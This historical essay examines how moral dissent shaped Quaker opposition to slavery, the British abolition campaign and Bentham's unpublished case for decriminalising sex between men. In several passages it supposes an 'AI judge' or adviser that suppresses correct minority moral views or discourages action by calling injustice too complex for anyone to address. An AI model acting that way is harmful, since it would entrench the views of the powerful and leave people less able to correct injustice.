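Others soon rediscovered the case against slavery. In 1693 followers of George Keith, who had split from the main body of Quakers, printed a tract in New York that called slaves stolen goods. The Yearly Meeting did not want advice from a breakaway group. In 1696 two respected members, William Southeby and Cadwalader Morgan, asked it to ban importing and owning slaves. This time it advised Friends not to encourage the "bringing in of any more", but set no penalty. In 1698 Robert Pyle, who had been thinking of buying a slave, wrote about a dream in which he could not climb a ladder to heaven while carrying a black pot. Soderlund finds racist overtones in the dream that other Quaker abolitionists avoided. Pyle nevertheless reached their conclusion and suggested that quarterly meetings oversee the freeing of slaves.

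The most persistent pressure came from Chester, south-west of Philadelphia, where whole meetings took up the cause. In 1711 the Chester Monthly Meeting complained about Friends who bought imported slaves. The Yearly Meeting asked London Quakers for advice, and they admitted that the trade broke the Golden Rule but declined to ban it. Chester tried again in 1715, with its quarterly meeting's unanimous backing. The Yearly Meeting told members who imported slaves to stop, but it also told all members not to judge one another, "either in public or private", for keeping slaves.

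Chester raised the issue again the next year. The Yearly Meeting answered that it had already dealt with the matter, but asked Friends to avoid buying newly imported slaves where they could, so as not to offend those who objected. It called this request "only caution and not censure". By 1729 Chester was arguing that the rules were inconsistent, because they forbade Quakers to import slaves but allowed them to buy slaves whom somebody else had imported.

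The Yearly Meeting put the question to the local meetings. Soderlund shows that two of the New Jersey quarterly meetings, Shrewsbury and Gloucester-Salem, supported Chester. In a third, Burlington, a single monthly meeting opposed any change, which kept Burlington, and therefore the Yearly Meeting, from agreeing. In 1730 the Yearly Meeting advised Friends to be "very cautious" about such purchases. Deciding by consensus helps minorities in some ways, but here it favored whichever side was content with the existing rule.

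### The overseers of the press

Quakers who wanted to publish on religious matters had to show their text to a committee, the overseers of the press. According to *Scripture, Silence, and Institutional Power* (2026), the practice of reviewing manuscripts for anything likely to cause contention began in 1718. By the 1740s, at least five of the committee's seven members owned slaves. Soderlund writes that the overseers refused every paper against slavery until 1753.

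A seemingly neutral rule against contention was bound to favour slaveholders, because a pamphlet that criticises an accepted practice causes a quarrel. An overseer could therefore turn down an antislavery text in good conscience without judging its arguments.

The overseers had no power over printers who were not Quakers, so authors could use them to publish without permission. But doing so was a breach of unity, for which a meeting could disown the author. Southeby did it in 1716, and his meeting censured him and threatened to disown him, though he seems to have died a member in good standing. The Quakers of Newport, Rhode Island, disowned John Farmer, an English visitor who called on Quakers to free all their slaves, and in 1718 the Yearly Meeting condemned his publications.

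Ralph Sandiford, a convert from Liverpool, did the same in 1729. The Pennsylvania Assembly had just cut the duty on imported slaves, and Sandiford was tired of cautions that led to no discipline. He persuaded the young Benjamin Franklin to print a tract against slavery. A second edition in 1730 described buyers in the West Indies inspecting naked captives. Sandiford appealed to London for support and got none. His fellow Quakers disowned him, and he moved to a log cabin outside the city, where he died in 1733, aged 40.

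One of his last visitors was Benjamin Lay, a former sailor just over four feet tall. Lay had kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw an enslaved man kill himself to escape another whipping. His biographer, Marcus Rediker, tells his story in *The "Quaker Comet" Was the Greatest Abolitionist You've Never Heard Of* (Smithsonian magazine, 2017). Lay stood outside a meetinghouse with one bare foot in deep snow, and when passers-by worried about his health, he asked why they felt nothing for the half-clothed slaves in their fields. He interrupted slave owners whenever they rose to speak. Soderlund adds that Lay once kidnapped a Quaker child to show the parents what African families suffered.

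Franklin also printed Lay's book, *All Slave-Keepers That Keep the Innocent in Bondage, Apostates*, which is dated 1737, though Rediker puts its printing in August 1738. Lay called slaveholding the greatest sin in the world and demanded that the Quakers expel everyone who practised it. In September 1738 he went to the Yearly Meeting at Burlington, New Jersey, with a military uniform and a sword under his coat and a hollowed-out book containing a bladder of red pokeberry juice. He told the assembly that God would shed the blood of those who enslaved their fellow creatures, ran the sword through the book, and spattered the people sitting near him.

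The Yearly Meeting advertised in the newspapers that it rejected Lay's book, and his own meeting expelled him. Sources disagree on the order of events. In Friends Journal's *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, he has already lost his membership when he walks into the Burlington meetinghouse, while TriCollege Libraries' *Benjamin Lay* treats the pokeberry juice as the final provocation. Angell, in *The Fearless Benjamin Lay*, a review of Rediker's biography, explains that the meeting officially expelled him over a fault in the certificate he had brought from England, where Quakers in Colchester had disowned him twice for disrupting worship. It seems very likely that his opposition to slavery was the real cause. But Lay had been a nuisance to Quaker ministers before slavery became his main subject, so his expulsion doesn't clearly show how the leaders treated the opinion itself.

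Antislavery arguments still reached print, but the overseers made publishing them a risk to the writer's membership and ensured that readers saw them as attacks by outsiders. This probably made published opposition to slavery look more extreme than opposition as a whole, because the people willing to lose their membership were the angriest. The patient Friends of Chester followed the rules, and their objections appeared only in the minutes. Others said nothing. Lay complained that some Quakers who owned no slaves kept quiet because they liked being guests of rich men who did.

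### The same committee under new members

The minister Robert Jordan died in 1742, and John Kinsey, the Yearly Meeting's clerk, died in 1750. Both had been among Lay's chief opponents. In 1752 the Yearly Meeting appointed six new overseers, and the overseers now included Anthony Benezet, a schoolteacher and committed opponent of slavery.

John Woolman, a New Jersey tailor, wrote a bill of sale for an enslaved woman in 1742 at his employer's request, but told both his employer and the buyer that he thought slaveholding inconsistent with Christianity. In 1746 he travelled through Maryland, Virginia and North Carolina, saw slavery on a much larger scale, and drafted an essay against it. He kept the draft for years. According to Holcomb, he understood the Quaker hierarchy and knew that publishing without its consent would achieve nothing. He submitted *Some Considerations on the Keeping of Negroes*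 after the new overseers took their seats, and they published it in 1754. Mark Kaharas, in a short history of that year, calls it the most widely distributed antislavery essay that any Quaker had yet written.

The Yearly Meeting issued its own letter against slavery in the same year, probably written by Benezet. The letter made several of the Germantown arguments, including those about the Golden Rule, the theft of human beings and the breaking up of marriages. It added that people who grow used to an evil become worse at judging it. Cataloguers credit Benezet with a later pamphlet, *Observations on the inslaving, importing and purchasing of Negroes* (1760), which combined his case with advice from the London Yearly Meeting. An argument for which Sandiford had lost his membership now went out to every congregation with the leadership's approval.

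So the committee that had held back antislavery writing for decades helped to spread it once the members changed. Any single adviser in such a central position, including an AI judge, could likewise suppress a correct minority view or promote one. But the overseers were a weaker obstacle than an AI judge might be. They intervened only when an author wanted to publish, after he had already made up his mind. Unlike an AI judge, they also grew old and died, and their successors came from a generation that had heard the arguments.

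The rules changed in three stages. In 1758 the Yearly Meeting barred members who bought or sold slaves from its business meetings and refused their donations. It also urged owners to free their slaves and sent Woolman and three others to visit these owners at home, but it did not yet punish those who refused. Friends Journal's *Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, 1758* credits a speech by Woolman with ending the delay. The speech may have been decisive, but the minute also mentions proposals from several quarterly meetings, so Woolman was not alone in pressing for change. When a visitor told Lay about the 1758 decision, Lay said that he could die in peace. He died a few months later. In 1774 the Yearly Meeting made buying, selling or giving away slaves grounds for disownment, and in 1776 it extended the penalty to owners who refused to free the people they held.

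### Lay's manner and Woolman's

Lay and Woolman faced different leaders, so comparing their results cannot separate the effect of Lay's fury and Woolman's gentleness from the effect of timing. Soderlund comes close to crediting Woolman's success to his gentler manner when she calls Lay "the wrong man at that time" and Woolman the right man for the 1750s.

Chester is a better test. Its members were polite, used the official channels and had the support of whole meetings, yet in nearly twenty years they obtained little more than advice. Courtesy was not enough while slaveholders led the Yearly Meeting. Woolman himself found this out in Virginia in 1757, when, according to *Black Resistance in the Ending of Quaker Slaveholding in Virginia and Maryland* (Fussell 2022), he discovered that the Virginia Quakers had weakened their official question about importing slaves. He stood up and told them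 that the people they bought were captives of war or had been stolen. Nobody contradicted him, but the weakened wording stayed. The Virginia Quakers did not make slaveholding grounds for expulsion until 1784.

There is no historical example of a protester like Benjamin Lay under sympathetic leaders. Rediker says Lay was the last of the few Quakers whom meetings disowned for protesting against slavery. After 1752, someone like him might have led the Yearly Meeting to act against slavery sooner or driven undecided members away.

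Woolman's approach had a clear advantage in private conversation. In 1756 a dying neighbour asked him to write a will leaving an enslaved child to one of the neighbour's own children. Woolman declined and, according to Quakers in the World's *Eliminating Slavery amongst Quakers*, persuaded the man to free the child instead. He also insisted on paying for the work that slaves did for him when he stayed in their owners' houses. When a rich man invited Lay to breakfast, Lay asked whether he kept slaves and walked out when the man said yes. Lay's host would probably not have gone to him for advice about a will.

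Lay's defenders credit him with a different kind of influence. Benjamin Rush, the physician who wrote the first account of Lay's life in 1790, thought that Benezet's meekness would probably not have been enough for the work Lay did. Soderlund, too, thinks that Lay probably encouraged the younger opponents of slavery who took over in the 1750s. This is plausible, since nearly everyone in Pennsylvania had heard of him, but there is little direct evidence. Fussell suggests that the minister David Ferris may have taken his 1766 comparison of slaveholders to lepers from Lay's book, but this shows at most that Ferris remembered Lay's language.

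### Persuasion, turnover and money

Holcomb reports that more than three-quarters of leading Philadelphia Quakers owned slaves between 1706 and 1730, and about two-thirds between 1731 and 1751. After 1750 the share fell below one-third. Soderlund attaches great importance to who controlled the Yearly Meeting. In her account, wealthy and conservative men, many of them slaveholders, ran it in the 1730s, and opponents of slavery took control early in the 1750s.

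These figures show that the share of slaveholders among the leaders fell, but not that individual leaders changed their minds. The share would have fallen if reformers had replaced slaveholders on the important committees, even if no owner had freed anybody. It could also have fallen because owners had been persuaded, or because they no longer found slaves worth keeping.

Sottile's student journal article, *The Act of Manumission* (2007), gives some support to the economic explanation. Between 1730 and 1750, the share of Philadelphia's upper class who held slaves fell from 60 to 50 per cent. Among craftsmen and the middle class, the share rose from under 36 per cent to over 70 in the two decades before the Seven Years' War. Rich families could hire cheap German immigrants and did not need slaves to prove their status, whereas one extra worker could turn a craftsman's small profit into a good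 one. After 1758, rich Quakers had another reason to comply, because many had given up their seats in the Assembly during the war and a leading place in the Yearly Meeting was their main remaining source of influence.

But self-interest does not explain the form of the rules. An owner who merely had no further use for a slave would have sold him, and the Yearly Meeting penalised such sales from 1758. Freeing someone brought in no money and could be expensive, since the law required the owner to post a bond of £30 in Pennsylvania or £200 in New Jersey. The falling value of slaves to rich Quakers probably weakened resistance to the reformers, but it gave nobody a reason to require owners to take a loss.

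The historian Brycchan Carey, whom Holcomb quotes, credits both turnover and persuasion. He thinks younger Friends had grown up hearing the case against slavery and chose not to replace the slaves their parents had owned or freed. On this view Sandiford and Lay did persuade people, though seldom the elders they confronted. Soderlund's work on wills fits this quite well. In Woolman's township, six slaveholders died in the 1740s, and four freed at least one person. One was Woolman's grandfather, who in 1742 left a woman named Maria her freedom, some furniture, a cow and chickens. Six wills are a tiny sample, but the owners made them before Woolman had published anything and before the overseers changed.

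Carey's explanation seems the best of the three, because it accounts for both the long delay and its rather sudden end. The dissenters' arguments had little effect on the men in charge but reached the people who later replaced them. The Seven Years' War then gave the reformers an opportunity. Many Quakers took the war as God's judgment on their worldliness, and the 1758 minute cites it in asking owners to free their slaves.

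### The enslaved, and the two premises

The Quaker minutes leave out most of what enslaved people said. Fussell describes a tradition at Third Haven in Maryland that a Black Quaker woman once stood in the meeting and called on the slaveholders to free their slaves. They ignored her, and nobody recorded her name or the year. In 1759 James, an enslaved boy of 14, asked his owner's son, Warner Mifflin, who was the same age, whether James would always be in the fields while Mifflin went to study. Mifflin was angry and embarrassed, but he remembered the question for the rest of his life and later acted on it.

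Fussell thinks that such confrontations, along with escapes and arson, moved Quakers at least as much as Woolman's travels did. Five documented cases from Maryland and Virginia cannot settle that, and owners usually responded with violence. In 1751 Maryland authorities hanged two women, Grace and Jane, for burning a Quaker's tobacco barn. But Mifflin's recollection is as direct a record of moral persuasion as any in this history, and the person who persuaded him had no access to a press or a committee.

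The Quaker case fits premise 1 of the dampening argument, that moral corrections began as deviant verdicts, well as long as "deviant" means deviant among those in charge. By 1715 the whole Chester Quarterly Meeting agreed that Quakers should stop importing slaves, and most Quakers in Pennsylvania owned none. The verdict was unusual mainly among the merchants and officeholders who ran the Yearly Meeting.

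Good evidence also supports premise 2, that correction depended on people voicing such verdicts. The advice of 1696 followed the papers by Southeby and Morgan, and the Yearly Meeting said outright in 1716 that it was making a concession to Friends who objected to slavery. Without the complaints, the Meeting would have had no reason to say anything. But speaking up was far from sufficient, since more than forty years passed between that concession and the first real penalty.

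Woolman published his verdict on slavery during his lifetime but not his verdict on the taking of Native land, which allows a rough comparison. In 1763 he visited the Native town of Wyalusing and concluded that colonists like himself had destroyed the communities of the Lenape, whose land they had taken. He wrote this in his journal and in an essay, neither of which reached print until after his death. Soderlund finds no sign that he took the matter further or saw any chance of persuading his neighbours to give the land back. Perhaps nothing he published would have moved them, because every colonist lived on that land, while only some owned slaves. But the Quakers kept the land without ever having to answer him on the point.

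## The British campaign against slavery, 1787 to 1838

English Quakers petitioned Parliament against the slave trade in 1783, but Parliament quickly dismissed the petition. By 1838 slavery had ended in Britain's Caribbean colonies. Historians agree on most of what happened in between but disagree about how much of it the campaigners caused. Over the same years Britain industrialised, more men gained the vote, and enslaved people in the Caribbean rebelled. Some historians think one of these developments mattered more than the campaign.

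### Petitions, a boycott and two Acts of Parliament

On 22 May 1787, twelve men met in a Quaker printer's shop in London and formed the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. Nine were Quakers, whom the law kept out of Parliament, so the three Anglicans gave the group a better chance of influencing it. One of the Anglicans was Thomas Clarkson, then in his twenties, who made the cause his life's work.

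The Society set out to end only the trade in captives from Africa. British and colonial ships bought about 3.4 million people in this trade between 1662 and 1807, according to Royal Museums Greenwich. About 450,000 of them died on the crossing. The campaigners expected slavery itself to decline steadily once the supply of captives stopped, as the historian Christopher Leslie Brown explains in *Making Sense of Moral Change*.

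Clarkson toured the country to encourage petitions. The petitions of 1788 gathered over 100,000 signatures, according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. Figueroa and Fouka (2023) note in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* that Manchester's petition alone had 11,000, a fifth of the town's population. Planters, merchants and shipowners sent petitions of their own. William Wilberforce introduced the first bill against the slave trade, which the House of Commons rejected in 1791 by 163 votes to 88.

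The following spring, 519 petitions with more than 390,000 signatures reached Parliament within a few weeks, according to *The abolitionist campaigns*, a history for schools. It also estimates that at least 300,000 people stopped buying sugar grown by enslaved workers, while sales of sugar from India rose more than tenfold. The Commons now voted for gradual abolition, but the House of Lords delayed the measure, and war with revolutionary France soon made popular campaigns look dangerous.

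Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. Slavery did not decline as the campaigners had hoped, and in 1823 they founded a new society, whose full name included the words "mitigation and gradual abolition". The next year Elizabeth Heyrick published a pamphlet called *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition*, which made her a dissenter even among abolitionists. By the early 1830s the movement had adopted her demand. Figueroa and Fouka count at least 12,124 petitions up to 1833. They report that a fifth of British adults signed one in 1814 and again in 1833, although elsewhere they limit the 1833 figure to men over 15.

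The Abolition Act of 28 August 1833 freed more than 800,000 people (Anson and Bennett, 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835-43*). It did not cover some territories, including India. The government paid the owners £20 million, roughly £25 for each person freed, and gave nothing to the freed people themselves. Quartz puts the sum at 40% of the government's budget. The government did not finish paying off the debt it took on to pay the owners until 2015. According to the National Archives' *The 1833 Abolition of Slavery Act and compensation claims*, freed people over six became "apprentices", who remained tied to the estate and worked without pay. Apprenticeship ended in 1838.

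### Political opportunity and moral persuasion

Brown teaches at Columbia University and wrote *Moral Capital*, a history of the campaign's origins. He starts from the fact that people had disapproved of slavery for centuries without doing anything about it. Medieval lawyers already held that slavery was contrary to natural law. Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* gives the example of George Whitefield, an eighteenth-century evangelist who deplored the cruelty of slave owners in the American South but owned more than fifty slaves himself. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Brown compares this attitude with his own towards meat, which he eats even though he thinks he has no good excuse. He thinks historians need to explain why some people acted on their disapproval of slavery when most did not.

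His explanation is the American Revolution. When the colonists claimed natural rights against Parliament, British writers answered that slaveholders had no right to talk about liberty. The colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Neither side intended to free anyone, but by blaming each other they stopped treating slavery as a fact of life. If owning or trading slaves was shameful, opposing slavery was a sign of good character in a person or a nation. Britain's defeat also led some of its elite to ask what was wrong with the empire, and reformers such as Clarkson took advantage of that doubt.

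In *The Honor Code*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gives a related explanation, attributing the end of British slavery to a sudden change in what people considered honourable. The book's reviewer in The New York Review of Books described the idea to four knowledgeable friends, who were highly sceptical. But the idea fits the petitions fairly well, because they let people show publicly what kind of nation they wanted to belong to.

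There were few slaves in Britain, and Brown points out that a person who signed a petition in Nottingham gave up nothing by doing so. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence of deep conviction. People whose work depended on the trade reacted differently. *The Breakthrough 1787–92* records that in 1792 the journeymen carpenters of Liverpool, the main slaving port, discussed pulling down some abolitionists' houses if Parliament ended the trade. The boycott is better evidence of conviction, because people who joined it had to go without something they liked, week after week.

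Public opinion could not change the law by itself, and the opportunities in Parliament had other causes. In 1806 the prime minister, William Pitt, died, and the ministry that followed happened to include several long-standing opponents of the slave trade. It lasted about a year, and abolition was one of the few things its members could agree on. In 1832 the Reform Act gave more men the vote and brought in a Parliament with fewer supporters of the slave owners. Brown says that these shifts had almost nothing to do with slavery. But the campaigners had kept the issue before Parliament for decades, so politicians had a well-known proposal to take up when the balance of power changed. The demand for abolition came from the dissenters, but party politics probably determined when the two Acts passed.

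### Economic interest

Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain ended slavery because it no longer paid. In his account, profits from the slave trade helped to finance British industry, which then outgrew the sugar colonies. Britain had given those colonies a monopoly of its sugar market, which became expensive as rival producers appeared. Manufacturers who wanted wider markets turned against the planters.

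Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished the slave trade against its own economic interest. Slavery was still a major business for Britain. British ships carried more than half of all captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and in 1805 Britain's Caribbean colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar. Figueroa and Fouka also cite an estimate that Britain's efforts against slavery, including naval patrols and higher sugar prices, cost it about 1.8% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. Brown says he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it had become unprofitable.

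Drescher's reply seems decisive against the claim that the slave trade was failing in 1807. It is less effective against another part of Williams's argument, that sugar's share of the British economy shrank as industry grew, so fewer influential people had a reason to defend slavery, even though it was still profitable for slave owners.

Figueroa and Fouka tested this part of the argument with records from 9,134 English parishes. They compared parishes by features that existed long before the campaign, such as underground coal and fifteenth-century water mills, because industrial and rural parishes differed in many ways besides industry. Parishes with these advantages sent more antislavery petitions as British industry expanded. The same parishes also petitioned more for parliamentary reform and for the rights of religious minorities, so industrial growth seems to have strengthened reformers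 in general.

The votes in Parliament in 1833 suggest that money was only part of the reason. Among members with merchant interests, 30% had links to slave ownership, compared with 15% of the gentry, 7% of the titled nobility and one manufacturer. Manufacturers were the most favourable to abolition and slave owners opposed it, as one would expect from their incomes. But merchants were fairly neutral despite their many links to slavery, and the nobility leaned slightly against abolition despite having few. Members' views on free trade did not predict their votes, which counts against the idea that manufacturers supported abolition to attack the sugar monopoly.

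Industrialists used more words about harm and fairness in their speeches than other members did, even on subjects other than slavery. Counting words with a modern dictionary is a crude way to measure what someone believed in 1833. Still, the results fit the view that industry gave wealth and influence to people who were already inclined to oppose slavery and had little to lose by its abolition. Economic change had a similar effect among the Philadelphia Quakers, since those who could hire free workers found it easier to agree with Woolman.

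### Revolts in the Caribbean

In August 1791 enslaved people revolted in Saint-Domingue, the richest slave colony in the Americas. They defeated their French owners and then a French army, and in 1804 the colony became the independent state of Haiti. Royal Museums Greenwich counts the revolt among the key events in the history of abolition.

The revolt's effect on the British Act of 1807 is less clear. Animal Charity Evaluators reports a consensus among historians that the threat of uprisings played no major part in that decision, and that opponents of abolition invoked it far more often than supporters did. Abolitionists could say the revolt showed that importing more captives was dangerous, while planters could blame the bloodshed on talk of freedom.

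The evidence that resistance mattered is better for 1833. At Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica stopped work, and many burned estates. The authorities put down the rebellion within weeks and executed hundreds. University of South Wales' *Cardinal Newman* attributes emancipation to a series of political crises that had split the Tory coalition protecting slavery, and to resistance in the Caribbean, which had convinced legislators that slavery could not last. The Reform Act became law within months of the rebellion, so nobody can measure the effect of either alone. The rebellion may well explain why Parliament acted so soon after reform, rather than continuing to debate gradual measures for years.

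### Anderson on argument and contention

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks that philosophers give moral argument too much credit for abolition. She argued this in a 2014 lecture on Britain and in a later paper on American slavery, *Moral Bias and Corrective Practices*. The lecture opens with John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's summary, *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious but captained slave ships without any moral scruples. He came to look back on this with horror only after abolitionists had begun to seriously challenge the trade. Anderson uses him as an example of how powerful people mistake their own interests for what is right.

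In the paper, she argues that the usual methods of moral philosophy did not correct this bias:

- Abolitionists appealed to abstract principles, such as the equality of all people before God. Slaveholders accepted the principles and denied that slavery violated them.
- Abolitionists asked slaveholders to imagine themselves enslaved. A slaveholder could answer that in that position he would want a kind master, and that he was one.
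- Philosophers recommend adjusting one's principles and one's judgments about particular cases until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium. But white abolitionists and slaveholders shared many racist and biblical premises, and a person who began from these could make a defence of slavery fit together quite well.

Ryrie (2015), in *How we Learned that Slavery is Wrong*, describes a pattern that supports her view. Protestants had long regarded slavery as a tolerable evil. As some attacked it more forcefully, others began to defend it as good.

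Anderson believes that "contention" did more. By this she means practices in which people complain about the rules imposed on them, demand new ones, and make it hard for others to carry on as usual. Examples include petitions, boycotts, strikes, running away and breaking tools. She adds that the people the rules oppress must take part, because otherwise reformers keep the biases of their own class.

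*Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018) gives the example of the French philosopher Condorcet, who wanted women to have equal rights at once because withholding them violated women's rights. He said the same about the rights of enslaved people, yet he proposed a plan that would have kept most enslaved people born in his day in slavery for decades, partly to protect the owners' fortunes.

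Anderson's most persuasive example is her reply to American slaveholders, who wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than factory workers in the North. She points out that enslaved people continually escaped to the North, while no free workers went south and asked to become slaves. By escaping, the fugitives refuted the slaveholders' claim and supplied evidence that philosophers could not have produced through reasoning alone.

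Her argument draws a general rule from very few cases, and the British case fits it only in part. The campaign before 1807 was contentious, but most participants were free and lived thousands of miles from the plantations. The Quaker history also fits her argument poorly, since the arguments against slavery seem to have persuaded a younger generation even though they failed with slaveholding elders. Argument and contention are also hard to separate. The 390,000 people who signed petitions in 1792 put pressure on Parliament, but somebody first had to persuade them to sign.

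Contention can also force people to change their conduct without changing their minds. When Parliament freed the enslaved, it paid the owners as if for the loss of legitimate property, which suggests that many members still accepted the owners' main claim. Anderson could reply that beliefs follow institutions, and that hardly anyone defends slavery once people have lived without it for a few generations. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, another 2014 lecture, she describes the aftermath of slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a set of experiments in living, in which freed people disputed the terms of their work and so changed what others understood by freedom.

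People can also use contention for bad causes. The Liverpool carpenters were working people who threatened to disrupt a reform they hated. Anderson accepts that movements can be reactionary, and she compares contention to the double-blind trial in medicine, which makes a result more reliable without guaranteeing that it is true. The comparison works only if contention exposes the biases of the powerful more often than it spreads the biases of the crowd, and we cannot establish that from a few successful movements.

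Contention by the oppressed cannot be necessary for all moral progress. Many countries have laws against cruelty to animals and laws that protect infants, though neither group can campaign. Future generations cannot organise either, so if progress required victims to take part in the struggle, no society could ever improve its treatment of them. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, look to the British campaign for lessons that opponents of animal farming could use. A weaker version of Anderson's claim seems right: when the victims cannot object for themselves, their advocates have only argument and their own protests, and progress will probably be slower and more biased towards what suits the advocates.

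### A consensus that left out the enslaved

The early abolitionists were a small minority in Parliament in 1787, but probably not among all the people slavery affected. The 1833 Act freed about twice as many people as had signed the petitions of 1792, and Brown is sure that enslaved people in the Americas, if polled, would have said that their enslavement violated their rights as human beings, as children of God or as subjects of the king of Kongo. Brown says that none of the leading abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all of the leading abolitionists assumed freed people would go on working much as before.

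A few Black writers reached the British public. Olaudah Equiano, enslaved as a boy, published an autobiography in 1789, and Clarkson encouraged its sale. The Open University therefore overstates the case in calling British antislavery an "abolitionism from above" that did not connect with the voices of former slaves. But Equiano was an exception, and the campaign's famous emblem, a kneeling man in chains asking "Am I not a man and a brother?", came from an English pottery.

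People can object to their own enslavement without objecting to slavery. Brown mentions princes from what is now Nigeria who traded in slaves until traders captured them and shipped them to the Americas. The princes later reached England, returned to West Africa, and went back to slave trading. They seem to have thought that slavery was meant for other people. For most of history, people who protested usually objected to their own enslavement, and even those who had suffered from slavery rarely demanded that it end for everyone. Brown thinks this pattern was weaker in the Americas, where race marked even free Black people as possible slaves and gave them more reason to oppose the whole system.

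This affects the first premise of the dampening argument, that moral corrections began as deviant verdicts. The verdict that slavery was unjust to the enslaved was deviant only among people with power. The plan to abolish it by law was unusual, as was the belief that this could succeed. An AI judge that had learned its morals from published writing could have made the consensus of 1787 look even more solid, since enslaved people had produced very little of that writing. A judge that gave equal weight to everyone affected might have reached the abolitionists' verdict even if no free person had dissented.

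The second premise, that corrections depended on people reaching and voicing such verdicts, also needs some adjustment. By the 1780s many people in Britain would have agreed that slavery was wrong, but few thought they should do anything about it. An adviser that readily condemned slavery but told each person it was a complex problem beyond any individual's control could have done more to prevent the campaign than one that defended slavery.

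### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was contingent, meaning that history could easily have gone another way. He concludes that people should not assume moral values will keep improving. Much of his evidence comes from Brown, who told 80,000 Hours that abolition was "very unlikely" given the state of the world in the eighteenth century. Brown is more cautious in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, where he denies that today's consensus against slavery was inevitable but adds, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent."

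He comes closest to reconciling these statements when he separates the start of the movement from its success. He thinks a movement against slavery was very unlikely to arise. Once one existed, and each generation took up the fight again, some law against the slave trade or slavery itself became much more probable.

80,000 Hours argues that abolition was contingent because slavery existed in most civilisations for thousands of years, but a lasting campaign to abolish it began only once. If abolition had been bound to happen, several societies should have produced such campaigns independently. Brown adds that the idea of natural rights had been available for centuries without leading anyone to organise against slavery. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, because it remained profitable and other countries gave it up only under British influence or pressure.

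Critics can answer that the Roman Empire and medieval Europe are weak evidence about the nineteenth century, because they had no cheap newspapers, no factories and no large middle class that could petition an elected parliament. Perhaps nearly every society with these things would eventually have turned against slavery. The first to do so would then have set an example for the rest, and historians would see just one independent movement, as they do now, so counting movements cannot settle the question.

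Pennsylvania passed a gradual emancipation law in 1780, seven years before the London committee met, and revolutionary France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, so Brown's claim that no country acted independently of Britain is too strong. But Napoleon restored slavery in 1802, which supports Brown's view that nothing guaranteed abolition.

Brown rejects the theory that people turn against slavery as they grow richer and better educated. The wealthiest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, and the Netherlands had grown rich without producing a campaign like Britain's. He is more sympathetic to the idea that wider voting rights helped, because they gave influence to people who were prosperous enough to take part in politics but owned no slaves. Wider voting rights did not guarantee peaceful abolition, however, since the United States gave the vote to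 most white men and still needed a civil war to end slavery.

Some form of abolition looks likely after the 1780s, but its date looks very uncertain. A different ministry in 1806 or a failed Reform Act could have delayed it by many years. Someone who believes slavery was bound to end can therefore still give the campaigners a great deal of credit. If they brought emancipation forward by even one generation, they spared hundreds of thousands of people a lifetime of slavery.

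## Bentham's unpublished defence of same-sex relations

Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher who founded modern utilitarianism, concluded around 1785 that the law should not punish consensual sex between men. At the time, English courts could hang men for it. Bentham had still not published his argument when he died in 1832, so hardly anyone in his lifetime read it, though historians can now follow his reasoning closely. His case shows that a person can reach a correct moral verdict without it having any effect.

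The essay appeared as *Offences Against One's Self* (Bentham, 1978), and its editor, Louis Crompton, considers it the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England. Bentham called his subject "paederasty", which Sverdlik (2024), in *Bentham's Project of Applied Ethics, c.1780*, takes to mean sex between consenting adult men. The argument fits that case best, although many of Bentham's Greek and Roman examples involved boys.

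### The alleged harms

Bentham's principle of utility judges acts and laws by the pleasure and pain they produce. He wrote that he had been "tormenting" himself for years to find a reason for punishing same-sex relations so severely, but could find none based on this principle. Sverdlik explains that Bentham meant his penal code to prohibit an act only if the act did more harm than good and punishing it would do more good than harm.

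Bentham first argued that the act does no direct harm, because both partners are willing and get pleasure from it. If one is unwilling, it is a different offence, a kind of rape. He added that the act does not frighten other people, as a robbery does, because it involves only those who choose to take part. Any example it set could only lead others to do something equally harmless.

Bentham then considered the less direct harms that respected writers had alleged. Montesquieu thought the practice weakened men. Bentham knew of no physiological reason to believe this, and he pointed out that the Greeks and Romans, who practised it widely, were reputed to be stronger and braver than any modern nation. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that it ruins soldiers, though it does not rule out a small effect on health.

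Voltaire had written that sex between men would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham replied that men need only a tiny part of their sexual energy to father as many children as women can bear, and that population depends on the supply of food. He added that universal celibacy really would end the human race. If concern for population justified burning men who had sex with men, he wrote, then "monks ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire".

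Bentham took the possible harm to women more seriously, because he held that their interests deserved the same attention as men's. European society condemned women who had sex outside marriage, so he thought the main losers would be women who failed to find husbands because men preferred each other. He expected few such women, since men also married for children, family alliances and companionship.

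This part of the argument depends on Bentham's mistaken belief that desire between males came mostly from keeping boys away from girls, and that almost no man felt it exclusively. Some men do, and more of them would presumably stay single if the law did not punish them. But his conclusion still holds, because a woman gains little from marrying a man who cannot desire her.

Punishment also enabled blackmail. A blackmailer needed only to have been alone with his victim for a few minutes, since the alleged act would leave no physical evidence, and an innocent man might pay to protect his reputation. According to *The Improlific Appetite*, a 1985 New Republic review of Crompton's book on the period, the judges of the King's Bench ruled in 1779 that this kind of extortion was equivalent to highway robbery at gunpoint.

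### Whether disgust counts as a harm

Bentham concluded that the real motive for the law against sex between men was antipathy, the hatred people feel for conduct that disgusts them. England had made it a capital crime before it punished most kinds of fraud. Bentham noted that James I hated both Anabaptists and tobacco. James had an Anabaptist burned, but he had no pretext at the time for burning smokers, so he wrote a book against smoking.

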